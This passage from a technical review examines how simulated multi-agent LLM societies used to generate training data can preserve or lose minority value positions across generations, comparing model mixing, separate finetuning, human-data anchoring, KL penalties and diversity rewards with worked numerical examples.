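Sela cites two other studies in support of mixing models, but neither replicates the result on values. El Kandoussi found that groups of different models behaved in more varied ways than groups of identical ones. The agents in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (2026) seem to differ in ethical doctrine, and the study doesn't compare models. How a group is organized still affects its variety when models are mixed. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that simulated junior researchers with no leader produced more varied research proposals than simulated experts from different fields, and this ranking held when the agents ran on different models.

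Mixing models has a weaker effect on questions with correct answers. Sela cites an experiment on reasoning tasks in which mixed models converged as much as identical ones. Sela suggests that models can agree on such tasks because the evidence points to one answer, while on value questions they agree because of shared training, which mixing disrupts. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and procedures, and nobody has run the same mixture on both kinds of question.

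*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* offers another explanation for such differences. On its factual tasks, mixing models helped only by producing more distinct answers before discussion. Among groups with equally varied starting answers, the number of different models made no further difference. If value questions work the same way, mixing models should help with instantiation but not with retention. Qian's results fit this explanation, since mixed groups were about as stable as the others.

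*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that debate among copies of one model often does no better than a majority vote with the same computing budget. One explanation is that debate behaves like a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, so that on average nothing is gained. If a minority position starts with 10% of the agents and its share follows a martingale until everyone agrees, it takes over in 10% of the societies and disappears in the other 90%.

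Mixing models may create a new way to lose a minority position, because some models have more influence than others. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), influence became highly asymmetric when five different models discussed a topic. In Roytburg and Ippolito's network, the same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when run on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b. If comments or ratings decide what enters the training set, a position assigned to an unpopular model starts at a disadvantage.

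The disadvantage seems to come from the writing. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for post length and style, the model's identity added almost nothing to their predictions. Having one model rewrite all the answers in the same style before the agents rate them might therefore help, as long as the rewriting doesn't tone down the unusual opinions.

There is little evidence about many rounds. Roytburg and Ippolito cite an experiment by Kong and colleagues in which groups of different models still became more alike in content over time.

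It is also unclear whether mixing models is better than prompting. Sela concludes that better prompts could not have produced an effect this large, but never tested alternative prompts. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, found that a single sentence naming an occupation made opinions clearly more varied on all seven models tested, and that adding demographic details often brought no further gain. Yao measured how far apart opinions were in meaning and did not mix models, so this effect can't be compared with Sela's. An experiment that used both methods would show whether their effects are additive.

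### After the first generation

Mixing models also conflicts with the last step of the procedure. If the newly trained model becomes the backbone of the next society, every agent again runs on the same model, and any later gain from mixing is lost.

Keeping the original seven models in every generation would avoid this but, as with reusing one outside model, the society could never contain a position that none of the models expresses. Yao cites evidence that different models tend towards similar viewpoints, so there may be many such positions. The alternative is to keep training several models, each on different data, so that they remain distinct.

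## Training the agents separately

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) started with identical copies of one model and trained each on its own answers, so that they would grow apart over five generations. The experiment covers steps 3 to 6 of the procedure. The agents had no personas and most of the questions were mathematical, so the results show whether agents stay different, but not whether a minority value position survives.

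### Copies that learn from their own answers

Each agent uses two copies of the base model: a generator, which writes first answers, and a critic, which revises them. The main experiments had three agents and two rounds of debate. One generation goes like this:

1. Each generator answers the problem alone.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a new answer for its own agent.
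3. The majority answer in the last round becomes the accepted answer. Nobody compares it with the correct solution.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that match the accepted one.
5. Each critic trains on its own agent's debates that ended in the accepted answer. In a fraction w of these, the agent started with a different answer. In the rest, it had the accepted answer from the start.

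The trained copies then begin the next generation. Suppose three agents first answer 12, 12 and 15, and all say 12 after the debate. The first two agents' generators each get a training example in their own words. The third agent's generator gets none, but its critic may train on the record of the agent moving from 15 to 12.

For comparison, Subramaniam and colleagues also trained a single model on accepted answers and let it play all the agents.

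### Five generations of mathematics

The researchers trained on 500 competition problems from the three easiest levels of a dataset called MATH and tested on another 500.

| Model | Untrained, answering alone | After one generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (4 billion parameters) | 45.6% | 58.8% | 66.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 16.6% | 22.5% | 28.2% |

Part of this gain comes from debate alone. Untrained copies of Phi-3 already reached 53.4% by debating, so the first generation of training added 5.4 points and the next four added 7.2.

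The single trained model peaked after one generation and then declined. At its peak it did almost as well as the separately trained copies (56.8% against 58.8% for Phi-3, with standard errors of about 2.2 points), so the evidence for separate training comes mainly from the later generations.

Subramaniam and colleagues also tried to make agents differ without training them separately. Adding labels to the prompt, such as GEN1 for the first generator, did not help. With Llama-3, labelled agents scored 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for unlabelled agents in an ordinary debate and 57.4% for separately trained agents. This is a weak test of personas, because a label like GEN1 gives an agent a task but no outlook. Raising the sampling temperature of the single trained model also worked less well than separate training.

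### How different the agents stayed

Subramaniam and colleagues tracked diversity over the generations with four measures and plotted the trends.

| Measure | What counts as diversity | Separate copies | Single trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A critic finds other agents' answers improbable | Rose | Lower |
| Embedding dissimilarity | Answers that match the majority lie far apart in a text-comparison model | Stayed level | Fell sharply |
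| Consensus | Agents' final answers differ from the majority's | Stayed level | Fell sharply |
| KL divergence | An outside model assigns different probabilities to different agents' answers | Held up | Lower |

Only the consensus measure directly detects when agents reach different conclusions. Embedding dissimilarity leaves out every agent that disagrees with the majority, so it could stay high even if no dissenters remained. Likelihood can rise just because each copy develops its own phrasing.

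Two conflicting answers to a mathematical problem can't both be right, so steady disagreement means that some agents keep making mistakes. On a value question, the same disagreement might be worth preserving. But a steady consensus score doesn't establish that any agent kept its position, because the score is one third whenever one of three agents dissents, whichever agent it is and whatever it says.

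Subramaniam and colleagues explain the growing differences with a small mathematical model. Each copy has a skill in three topics, and its skills add up to 1. A copy practises a topic more if it is slightly better at it, so training multiplies each skill s by (1 + s) and then rescales the skills to add up to 1 again. A copy that starts at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 moves to about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, and then to 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28.

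Diversity across the copies depends on luck, although the paper concludes that this process ensures it. If each of three copies specializes in one of three topics at random, the chance that every topic gets a specialist is only 2 in 9, or 22%. A given topic has no specialist 30% of the time. If the base model already favours one topic, all three copies will tend to specialize in it. Models do start out favouring some value positions, so copies left to specialize on their own may all move towards the same ones. A developer who wants a minority position in the society therefore has to assign it to a copy.

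### What the majority filter does to values

A majority vote on a question of value shows only which answer is most popular. Suppose two agents answer that grown children must take in a frail parent, and a third answers that they need not. The third agent's answer does not match the majority, so it is left out of the training data, and that agent trains only on questions where it agreed with the others.

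The effect on the critic may be worse. If the third agent gives in during the debate, the record can become a training example, but if it holds out, the filter discards the record. The critic is therefore trained on examples of giving in and none of holding out. With mathematics this teaches an agent to correct its mistakes, but with values it teaches a minority agent to join the majority. This follows from the selection rule, though Subramaniam and colleagues did not run the method on contested values.

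The method can preserve different reasons for the same answer. Three agents might all say that the parent must move in, one out of gratitude, one out of religious duty and one because care homes are expensive. A model trained on all three reasons would be more useful than one trained only on the first, but this variety doesn't include anyone who thinks the parent need not move in.

### Selecting within a position

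Developers could protect minority positions by comparing answers only with others that share the same position. They would assign each agent a position before training and keep the answers that express it, even if the other agents disagree. From these, they could select for quality, such as clear reasoning and accurate facts. Critics would train on debates in which the agent improved its argument without changing sides.

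If 90 agents hold position A, 10 hold position B, and each writes one answer, keeping the better half of the answers within each position leaves 45 A answers and 5 B answers. B's share stays at 10%, even if every A agent dislikes every B answer. The trained models don't have to be split in the same proportion. One model could write all the B answers, as long as they make up a tenth of the training set.

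This rule has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to decide which position an answer expresses, and a judge model like the one in Atif and colleagues' study might not recognize an unusual version of B. Second, the rule protects only labeled positions. If seven of the ten B agents argue from the children's independence and three from the parent's, a quality vote among the ten could eliminate the smaller group's argument.

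Each copy would still learn from its own text, generation after generation, and could turn into a caricature of its position. Mixing in human-written text might prevent this.

### A separate model for each culture

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) trained separate models on simulated discussions of values, though only for one generation (steps 1 to 5). It covered eight cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. In each dialogue, an English-speaking agent called Lily discusses a survey question with a delegate from another culture, such as Abdul, who represents Arabic culture. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes both parts. GPT-4 extracted the delegates' opinions from 41,000 dialogues, which were based on about 4,100 survey questions. *CulturePark* then trained a separate copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo on each culture's opinions.

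The pipeline comes close to selecting opinions within a position, where the position is a culture's survey answer. The prompt gives the delegate that answer and tells it to conform, which helps keep Abdul from drifting towards Lily's view. After the dialogue, a verification step removes opinions that are irrelevant or contradict the survey answer. A Korean opinion can therefore reach the Korean model without approval from German or Turkish agents.

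Within a culture, however, the same step removes dissent. If a culture's survey answer is that children must take in a frail parent, the step treats a disagreeing opinion from someone in that culture as an error. Li and colleagues had a reason to keep the step, because it improved their models' scores on content moderation tasks such as recognizing hate speech and spam. The average score rose from 0.451 to 0.486 for Arabic and from 0.636 to 0.678 for Chinese. A developer who judged the pipeline only by these scores would see deleting dissent as an improvement.

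A final step groups similar opinions and keeps one from each group. This could help rare opinions, since a reason that appears in ten dialogues would contribute as many examples as one that appears in 900, if the two fall into different groups. But this step comes after verification, so it can help only rare reasons for the usual answer.

Li and colleagues then gave the models Hofstede's questionnaire on cultural values. The trained models' answers were closer to the cultures' published scores than those of GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. In a separate test, 24 people learned about a culture by talking to a model and then took the questionnaire themselves. Those who had talked to a trained model came closer to the published scores, with an average distance of 176 compared with 216 for GPT-4. Many participants found GPT-4 vague and neutral even when instructed to act as a person from the culture,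 while the trained models gave clear opinions.

This is some evidence that separate training helps with instantiation. It is weak evidence, because only two people tested each model on each culture, and the published scores are averages that don't show results for minorities within a culture. Li and colleagues also note that they mostly trained models for cultures with plenty of data. The study didn't put the models together in a new society, so it can't show whether they would have kept their opinions there.

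### Community models that stay separate

Survey answers are not the only way to give a model its values. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes six copies of Mistral-7B, each trained on news articles or Reddit posts with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. For each question, these community models write comments, and a larger model uses them in one of three ways. It can summarize all the comments, answer from the one that best fits a requested outlook, or answer once per comment and average the resulting probabilities:

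d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

Here d_i is the larger model's distribution over possible answers after it reads community i's comment, and w_i is that community's share of the population. Suppose a community with a 10% share holds position B. If the larger model gives B a probability of 70% after reading that community's comment and 5% after reading any other, B's overall probability is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 11.5%. B doesn't lose influence by being unpopular, as with the fixed share in Falahati and colleagues' theorem.

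Summarizing preserves much less. On average, the final response reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and 33.8% of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. The larger model showed no significant bias against the left, the centre or the right, so the loss was not mainly political. But a pipeline that trained only on the summaries would miss about half of the comments in a single generation. Storing each comment as its own training example would avoid this.

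Keeping the models separate also makes the system easier to repair. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian cultures brought the system's answers 5.2% closer to survey results from Japan and India. Adding one trained on texts about African cultures brought them 6.7% closer to results from Nigeria and Kenya. The answers matched unrelated communities no worse than before. These gains are small, but a developer could restore a missing position in the same way, without retraining the other models.

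*Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that collecting large amounts of writing from particular communities may be hard, and that people who belong to several communities pose further problems. Hateful fringe groups could also get their own models, so someone has to decide which minority positions to include. The method involves no simulated discussion between the communities and no second generation. Later work has compared other methods with it, including the role-based one in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025).

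### How many ways to split the data

Separate training leaves less data for each model. Hodel and West (2025) measured how much this hurts performance over ten generations in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They split a fixed collection of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its part and wrote continuations of passages from it. They then pooled and shuffled the copies' output and divided it equally among the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on original passages that no copy had trained on.

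A single model did best at first because it had all the data. With 16 copies, each received only about 50,000 tokens and began with much higher perplexity. But the single model deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 improved. Averaged over all ten generations, four copies did best for both model families tested (OPT and GPT-2). With larger OPT models of 350 million parameters, the best number of copies rose to 16, the most that Hodel and West tried. The best number also kept rising when they continued the experiment with the smaller OPT model to 20 generations. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text barely changed it.

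The benefit came from the differences between copies. When Hodel and West gave two copies the same full dataset, the pair deteriorated much as a single model did. But they got lower perplexity by pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model than by pairing two models of the same family. They argue that a model has little to learn from text that resembles its own output, while text from a different model can correct its errors.

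This is good evidence that several models withstand repeated retraining better than one, but the way Hodel and West share the data would not protect a minority position. Suppose one of 16 models always expresses B and the others never do, so B makes up about 6% of the pooled text. After shuffling, every model trains on roughly 6% B. B's overall share is unchanged, but it is now a rare answer in every model instead of the consistent answer of one, and a small sample or a majority vote can easily remove it. Returning each model's text to the same model would keep B together but remove the exchange that Hodel and West credit with correcting errors.

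Such a loss would barely change perplexity, since a position found in 1% of the test passages has little effect on the average. Hodel and West also found that the spread of perplexity scores narrowed between the first and last generations for every group size, which suggests that the groups lost variety even where their average performance held up.

One of their smaller experiments is closer to the problem of minority communities. They trained one model on Wikipedia text and another on text from the Penn Treebank, then tested each on its own collection. The pair did better from the first generation than one model trained and tested on both, so splitting by community avoided the usual initial disadvantage. But the researchers had shortened the Wikipedia text so that both collections were the same length. A real minority would usually have far less text than the majority, so its model might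 start out much weaker.

### When every model learns from the group

Models that learn from one another are difficult to keep distinct. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had three models produce joint answers, for example through debate, and then trained each model on those answers. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the output of another model or a group. The improved models then worked together again, and the cycle repeated for three generations. On 15 tasks, mostly in reasoning and knowledge, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%.

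Feng and colleagues warn that a shared teacher may make the models more alike, and their results partly support this. In one setup, a router chose which of three specialized models answered each question. After the models trained on the chosen answers, the standard deviation of their scores was smaller on all 15 tasks. On one set of difficult reasoning problems, it fell from 7.13 points to 0.36. Models with similar scores can still give different answers, but these models had mostly lost the differences that made some better than others at particular tasks.

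To preserve specialization, Feng and colleagues also tried training each model on equal parts of its own answers, the strongest model's and the group's. This worked 4.67% better on average than training on the group's answers alone. But in the router setup, the models' scores still moved closer together on 13 of the 15 tasks.

Training on the mixture only delays the loss of a minority position. Suppose one model always expresses B at first, while the group's joint answers and the strongest model always express A. If training reproduces the proportions of A and B in the data, the first model expresses B in a third of its answers after one generation, a ninth after two and 4% after three. If its own answers made up 90% of the mixture, it would still express B 73% of the time after three generations, but only 35% after ten. B would last only if the group's answers included it or the first model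 trained only on answers that express it.

### One model at the end

Running separate models takes a lot of memory. Subramaniam and colleagues' method uses six trained copies of a model for three agents, and these took up between 120 and 240 gigabytes of GPU memory. A hundred agents would need 200 copies. The researchers suggest sharing weights between agents or distilling the debate into one model.

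Sharing weights is probably safer for minority positions. The community models in *Modular Pluralism* already use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights for each community and leaves the base model unchanged. Many agents can then share one base model while their trained values stay in separate files.

Whether distillation removes a minority position depends on what the final model trains on. If it trains only on the debates' winning answers, the position is lost. A model trained on every agent's answers, each labelled with the position it expresses, could in principle learn to express any of those positions on request. But Zhang and colleagues trained models on labelled answers from many survey respondents, and the models still gave nearly the same answer for every persona.

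A developer can limit the damage by distilling only the model that users will talk to and running the next society on the separate models. If the distilled model has lost a position, the separate model that still has it can write new examples.

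## Mixing in human-written data at every generation

Anchoring means adding human-written text to the selected answers each time a new generation trains, so that a position the models have lost can return. The research on anchoring covers steps 4 to 6 of the procedure. Almost all of it is about images, regression or general text, so any conclusion about value positions is an inference.

### Why selection removes differences in rating

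Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, first analysed a loop without human data, in which raters select from K candidates by the Bradley–Terry rule. They proved that the average of e^r over the model's answers, where r is the reward, grows in every generation by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) ÷ (highest value of e^r)

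The variance in reward has to vanish because the average reward can't exceed the highest reward. If the answers kept differing in reward, the average would keep growing until it passed that limit. In the long run, the model gives only the answers that had the highest reward at the start, in their original proportions to one another.

Variety can therefore survive if it doesn't affect the rating, but a minority position would survive only if raters liked it exactly as much as the most popular answer.

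### What a fixed share of human data guarantees

If human data make up a share a of every training set, Ferbach and colleagues' update becomes

p_next(x) = a · h(x) + (1 − a) · p(x) · H(x)

Here h(x) is the share of answer x in the human data, p(x) is its share in the current model's output, and H(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies p(x). H is always below K, so selecting from pairs (K = 2) can at most double an answer's share in one generation.

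Their theorem limits how far the model can move away from the human data. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the first model matches the human data, every later model satisfies

KL divergence ≤ −ln(1 − (K − 1)(1 − a)/a)

The theorem applies only if a is greater than (K − 1)/K. Human data must therefore make up more than half of the training set when each selection is between two candidates, more than 75% with four candidates and more than 95% with 20. This is a problem for developers who want to use Falahati and colleagues' scheme, because a small group needs many candidates per selection to keep its position alive.

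Even when it applies, the theorem guarantees little about minorities. With pairs and 80% human data, the limit on the divergence is 0.29. If a model completely lost a position with a 10% share but was otherwise unchanged, the divergence would be only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The theorem rules out such a loss only if human data make up more than about 91% of the training set.

The update rule provides a more useful guarantee. A position's next share is at least *a* times its share in the human data, because selected answers can't subtract from that amount. This floor holds for any number of candidates and any ratings, as long as the model reproduces the shares in its training set.

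Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, strengthened the theory but kept its main restriction. They proved that the loop settles on a single outcome if a is above the same threshold, (K − 1)/K. For a limited number of candidates, it is not yet known whether the loop always settles at lower shares. They also showed that a loop without an anchor is unstable, since a small change in the ratings can lead to a very different result. That makes sense if only the top-rated answers survive, because a small change can decide which answer ranks first.

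Zhao and colleagues model disagreement among the "heterogeneous" raters in their title as random variation around a shared reward. They do not model a tenth of the raters consistently preferring a different answer, so these raters are less relevant to minorities than the title suggests.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated their results with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they selected images by how confidently a classifier recognized them, the classes became increasingly unequal. When two thirds of every training set consisted of real images, the classes stayed roughly equal. But the classifier's confidence favoured some classes only indirectly, so this was an easier test than one in which a majority dislikes a minority's answer.

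### The floor in the invented society

In the invented society of 90 agents who hold position A and 10 who hold B, selection from pairs reduced B's share from p to p² in each generation. Now suppose that a share a of the training set is human text, a tenth of which expresses B:

p_next = 0.10a + (1 − a)p²

With 20% human text, B's share falls from 10% to 2.8%, then to 2.1%, and then stays near 2.0%. Without the human text, it would have fallen to 0.01% after two generations.

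| Human share of the training set | Share of the human texts expressing B | B settles near |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.1% |
| 79% | 10% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 50% | 19% | 10% |

An anchor that represents the population correctly thus prevents extinction but leaves B far below its human share. Raising the share of anchor texts that express B closes this gap much more efficiently than adding more representative text. A 20% anchor in which half the texts express B does more for B than a representative anchor of 79%.

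The result depends only slightly on the harsh selection rule. Under the Bradley–Terry rule with pairs and the average rating as the reward, B settles near 2.6% with a representative 20% anchor and near 6.0% with a 50% anchor.

Exempting the human texts from the selection step matters much more. If the developers pool them with the agents' answers and let the agents choose from pairs, the majority rejects the human B texts too. With 20% human text in the pool, B then settles near 0.04%, or one answer in 2,500.

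Small samples can also leave B out of the human data. If a training set contains 100 answers to each question and 20 of them are human, there is a 12% chance that none of the human answers to a given question expresses B. Reusing the same human texts in every generation would never restore B on that question, but using fresh texts would probably restore it within a generation or two.

### Adding data or replacing them

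Developers can also keep all the old data and add each generation's output to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with replacing the old data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on the new stories alone or on everything so far. Error on test stories rose with each generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated.

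The amount of data explains only part of the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with a growing, fully synthetic collection, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear regression. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is c × n with replacement. With accumulation, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

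which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. After ten generations, the error is 10c in one case and 1.55c in the other. Accumulation helps because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its random errors have less and less influence.

The most informative experiment about minority positions used pictures of faces. Accumulation kept the generated faces much more varied than replacement did, and they still differed in major features such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to generate less common details such as glasses and accessories.

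None of these experiments included selection by preference, which changes the outcome. An unselected synthetic story resembles the data used to train the model that wrote it, so adding it to the training data does little harm. Selected answers underrepresent the minority, and as they accumulate, they outnumber the human texts. In the invented society, suppose the first model trains on human text and each later one trains on that text plus an equal amount of selected output from every earlier model. B's share is 10% in the first model, then 5.5%, 3.8% and 2.9% in the next three, and 1.2% by the tenth. It continues towards zero because the human share of the data keeps shrinking.

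So human-written text has to remain a fixed share of the training set, which requires either adding more of it as the set grows or limiting how much synthetic text is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering and the addition of fresh real data in each generation to future work.

### Choosing the anchor to protect rare classes

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* comes closest to testing a deliberately unrepresentative anchor. It also used CIFAR-10, with simulated raters who at first preferred airplanes and whose taste drifted towards whatever the model produced. With no real images mixed in, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 generations.

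The researchers then tried to keep four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) at 8% or more. They assumed an image of a protected class costs 25 to 30 times as much to collect as one of an airplane or a car.

| Real images | Share of the training set | Protected classes after 20 generations | Cost per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 5.9–7.7% | 41,000 |
| All classes equally | 80% | 9.7–11.3% | 65,600 |
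| Chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 8.4–11.3% | 44,043 |

The specially chosen anchor met the target with far fewer real images than either of the others. It cost slightly more than the 50% anchor because its images were expensive. The figures come from single runs, but they fit the simple floor. For example, a 50% anchor with 10% trucks guarantees 5% trucks, and the model ended up with 6.7%.

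The anchor can't protect every class, because the guaranteed shares can't add up to more than the anchor's share of the training set. To guarantee 8% to a class with a 33% anchor, that class must make up about 24% of the anchor, so four such classes fill 97% of it. The optimal solution needs real images from at most one unprotected class, so the others may get none. In a society with dozens of minority positions, the method would save those that someone had named and might speed up the loss of the rest.

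The proof that the loop reaches a single stable outcome also covers almost no practical cases. At the selection strength in this experiment, it applies only if fewer than one image in ten billion is synthetic. The floor doesn't depend on this condition, which the researchers acknowledge is conservative.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also used CIFAR-10. Adding real images moved the classes back towards their original shares, but a limited amount was not enough when someone was manipulating the selection.

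### Human words in the prompt are not enough

An approach that needs less human text is to start each synthetic text with a few human-written words. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, provide some evidence that this doesn't replace an anchor. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on short biographies, then had it write new ones for the next generation. In one version, every new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one.

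The model recognized the occupations of one gender better than those of the other. This gap was 13.2 after training on human biographies and rose to 19.4 after five generations of synthetic ones. In a control trained only on human text, it stayed between about 11 and 13. The human openings therefore did not prevent the bias from growing.

The model's perplexity on its own training data improved over the same generations, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the model was improving. In another version, where the prompt included three complete human biographies as examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5, but the model was also getting worse at recognizing occupations in general.

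Proskurina and colleagues measured bias between groups rather than the survival of opinions, and they never mixed human and synthetic biographies in one training set. Their results show that repeated training on synthetic text, with no human text mixed in, can harm a group before the usual measures reveal it, but not how much human text would have prevented the harm.

### What the human texts must contain

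A representative sample of texts can misrepresent the population because some groups write less than others. If a tenth of the population holds B but writes only 2% of the available texts on the issue, a 20% anchor guarantees B a share of 0.4%. The selection of human data can also be skewed. Ferbach and colleagues cite a set of AI-generated images whose documentation includes a warning that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. For values, survey responses would at least show how many people hold a position, but a number on a scale doesn't contain the reasons a model needs to learn.

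Human-written data that leaves out a community can do active harm if developers also use it to filter synthetic data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied institutions that cannot pool their data, as is common in healthcare and finance. If each institution keeps only the synthetic samples that resemble its own records, it discards cases that are rare locally but matter overall, and diversity declines faster. Combining information from several institutions, without sharing the raw records, reduced the loss. A developer who filters simulated opinions by comparing them with texts from one country could likewise discard opinions that are rare there but matter overall.

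No one seems to have tested how the anchor's age affects value positions. An old collection preserves the distribution of opinion from when people wrote it. If B has grown from 10% to 20% of the population since then, the old texts would hold B near 2% in the invented society, while new ones would hold it near 4%. The old texts also lack the arguments people have made since. But texts from before chatbots spread are much less likely to include AI writing.

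Contamination by AI text weakens the anchor without changing its apparent size. If 30% of the supposedly human texts come from a model that never expresses B, the floor with a 20% anchor falls from 2% to 1.4%. The distinction between human and AI text can easily blur. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the models stayed close to AI text rather than to human writing.

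Raising B's share in the anchor also requires knowing which texts express B. For images, a classifier could identify frogs and trucks with at least 93% accuracy. Values are much harder to identify, as the weak agreement between people and the judge model in Atif and colleagues' study suggests. Asking writers to label their own texts would prevent some mistakes and let developers count the texts for each position. With only 50 texts for B, developers would have to repeat each one ten times to fill 500 places in the anchor, and the model may learn the texts' wording better than their reasoning.

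### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Many alignment methods already keep a model close to a reference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for answers that people prefer and penalizes it for moving away from the model it started as. Zhao and colleagues compare this penalty to mixing in data from a fixed source, and both slow the loss of diversity. But a penalty can only preserve what the starting model already expresses, while human texts can add what it lacks. If the starting model expresses B in 0.1% of its answers, even an overwhelming penalty leaves B at 0.1%.

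With a penalty of strength β, an answer's final probability is proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × e^(r/β)

Suppose the starting model expresses B in 10% of its answers and 10% of raters prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the raters' preferences give A a reward lead of ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, the odds of B are 1/9 from the starting model times 1/9 from the reward, or 1/81, so B's share falls to 1.2%.

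*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, designed to make the model's answers match the raters' preferences. In this example, the model would express B in 10% of its answers. This would help minorities only if the raters represent the population. In a simulated society the raters are agents, and the penalty would reproduce whatever distribution of opinion they have.

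Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It estimates an answer's reward by comparing the answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under a reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this estimate is unreliable for answers that the reference model rarely gives. These answers are likely to include rare minority positions.

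The penalty also offers much less protection if its reference model changes between generations. In the example above, keeping the original model as the reference holds B at 1.2% for as long as the ratings stay the same. If each generation uses the previous one as its reference, the odds of B shrink by another factor of nine each time, and its share falls to 0.14% after two generations. Ferbach and colleagues proved a related result, that t generations of selection from very many candidates are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. After ten generations, the effective penalty is a tenth as strong as after one.

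In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) observed a similar difference in practice. They gave models one of seven traits or beliefs, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about human nature, and repeatedly trained them on their own output. With DPO, several traits grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, which also served as the reference for the penalty. This amplification mostly stopped when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

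Without preference training, the traits usually stayed level or faded, and one lasted at least 20 cycles when there were enough examples. This suggests that training on synthetic text doesn't by itself make a model's dominant outlook more extreme. Roe and colleagues cite an exception involving opinions, a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which political bias grew over repeated training of GPT-2, a much older model. Roe and colleagues' own experiments gave each model a trait throughout its answers, so they can't show what happens to a view that appears in only a tenth of them.

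Restarting from the initial model makes anchoring more important in one respect, because it erases whatever earlier generations learned from human text, apart from what survives in their selected answers. After a restart, the human texts don't protect a generation whose training set omits them.

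## Rewarding diversity during training

Anchoring keeps a minority position alive by supplying human texts that express it. Developers can also add a diversity reward, a term in the training objective that favors answers unlike the others. This reward acts at steps 4 and 5 of the procedure. Most experiments with these rewards use stories, everyday requests and mathematics, though a few use survey opinions or moral perspectives.

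### A rarity bonus in the invented society

The effect of a simple diversity reward can be calculated for the invented society of 90 agents who hold position A (children must take in a frail parent) and 10 who hold B. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment. Agents still rate answers 6 for their own position and 4 for the other, and answers are still selected from random pairs, but each answer now also gets a bonus of b times the share of agents who do not hold the position it supports.

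An A answer scores 5.8 + 0.1b and a B answer scores 4.2 + 0.9b, so B wins a mixed pair only if b is greater than 2. This threshold doesn't depend on B's share, p, because A leads by 2(1 − 2p) in the ratings, B leads by b(1 − 2p) in the bonus, and the factor (1 − 2p) cancels when the two leads are compared.

With a bonus below 2, B vanishes as quickly as it did without one. Above 2, B's share rises from 10% to 19%, 34% and 57%. A is then the rarer position and gets the larger bonus, so B falls back to 32%, and the shares keep swinging between 25% and 75%. The softer Bradley–Terry rule removes the swings if the bonus is moderate. With b = 3, B's share rises from 10% to 13%, 17% and 22%, and eventually settles at 50%.

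So this bonus either fails to save B or makes it about as common as A. It rewards evenness and doesn't account for the fact that 10% of people hold B. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between covering the range of human answers and matching how often people give each one. Evenness may suit a developer who wants a model that can express every position, but it misrepresents the population if the model's answers are supposed to reflect how many people hold each view.

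### Choosing the rarest good answer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how developers choose the pairs of better and worse answers for DPO. Normally the pair consists of the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answer. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores the quality of each.
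3. Answers with scores near the top of the range go into one pool, and those near the bottom go into another. A setting called ρ determines how near. If ρ is 30%, each pool covers 30% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores.
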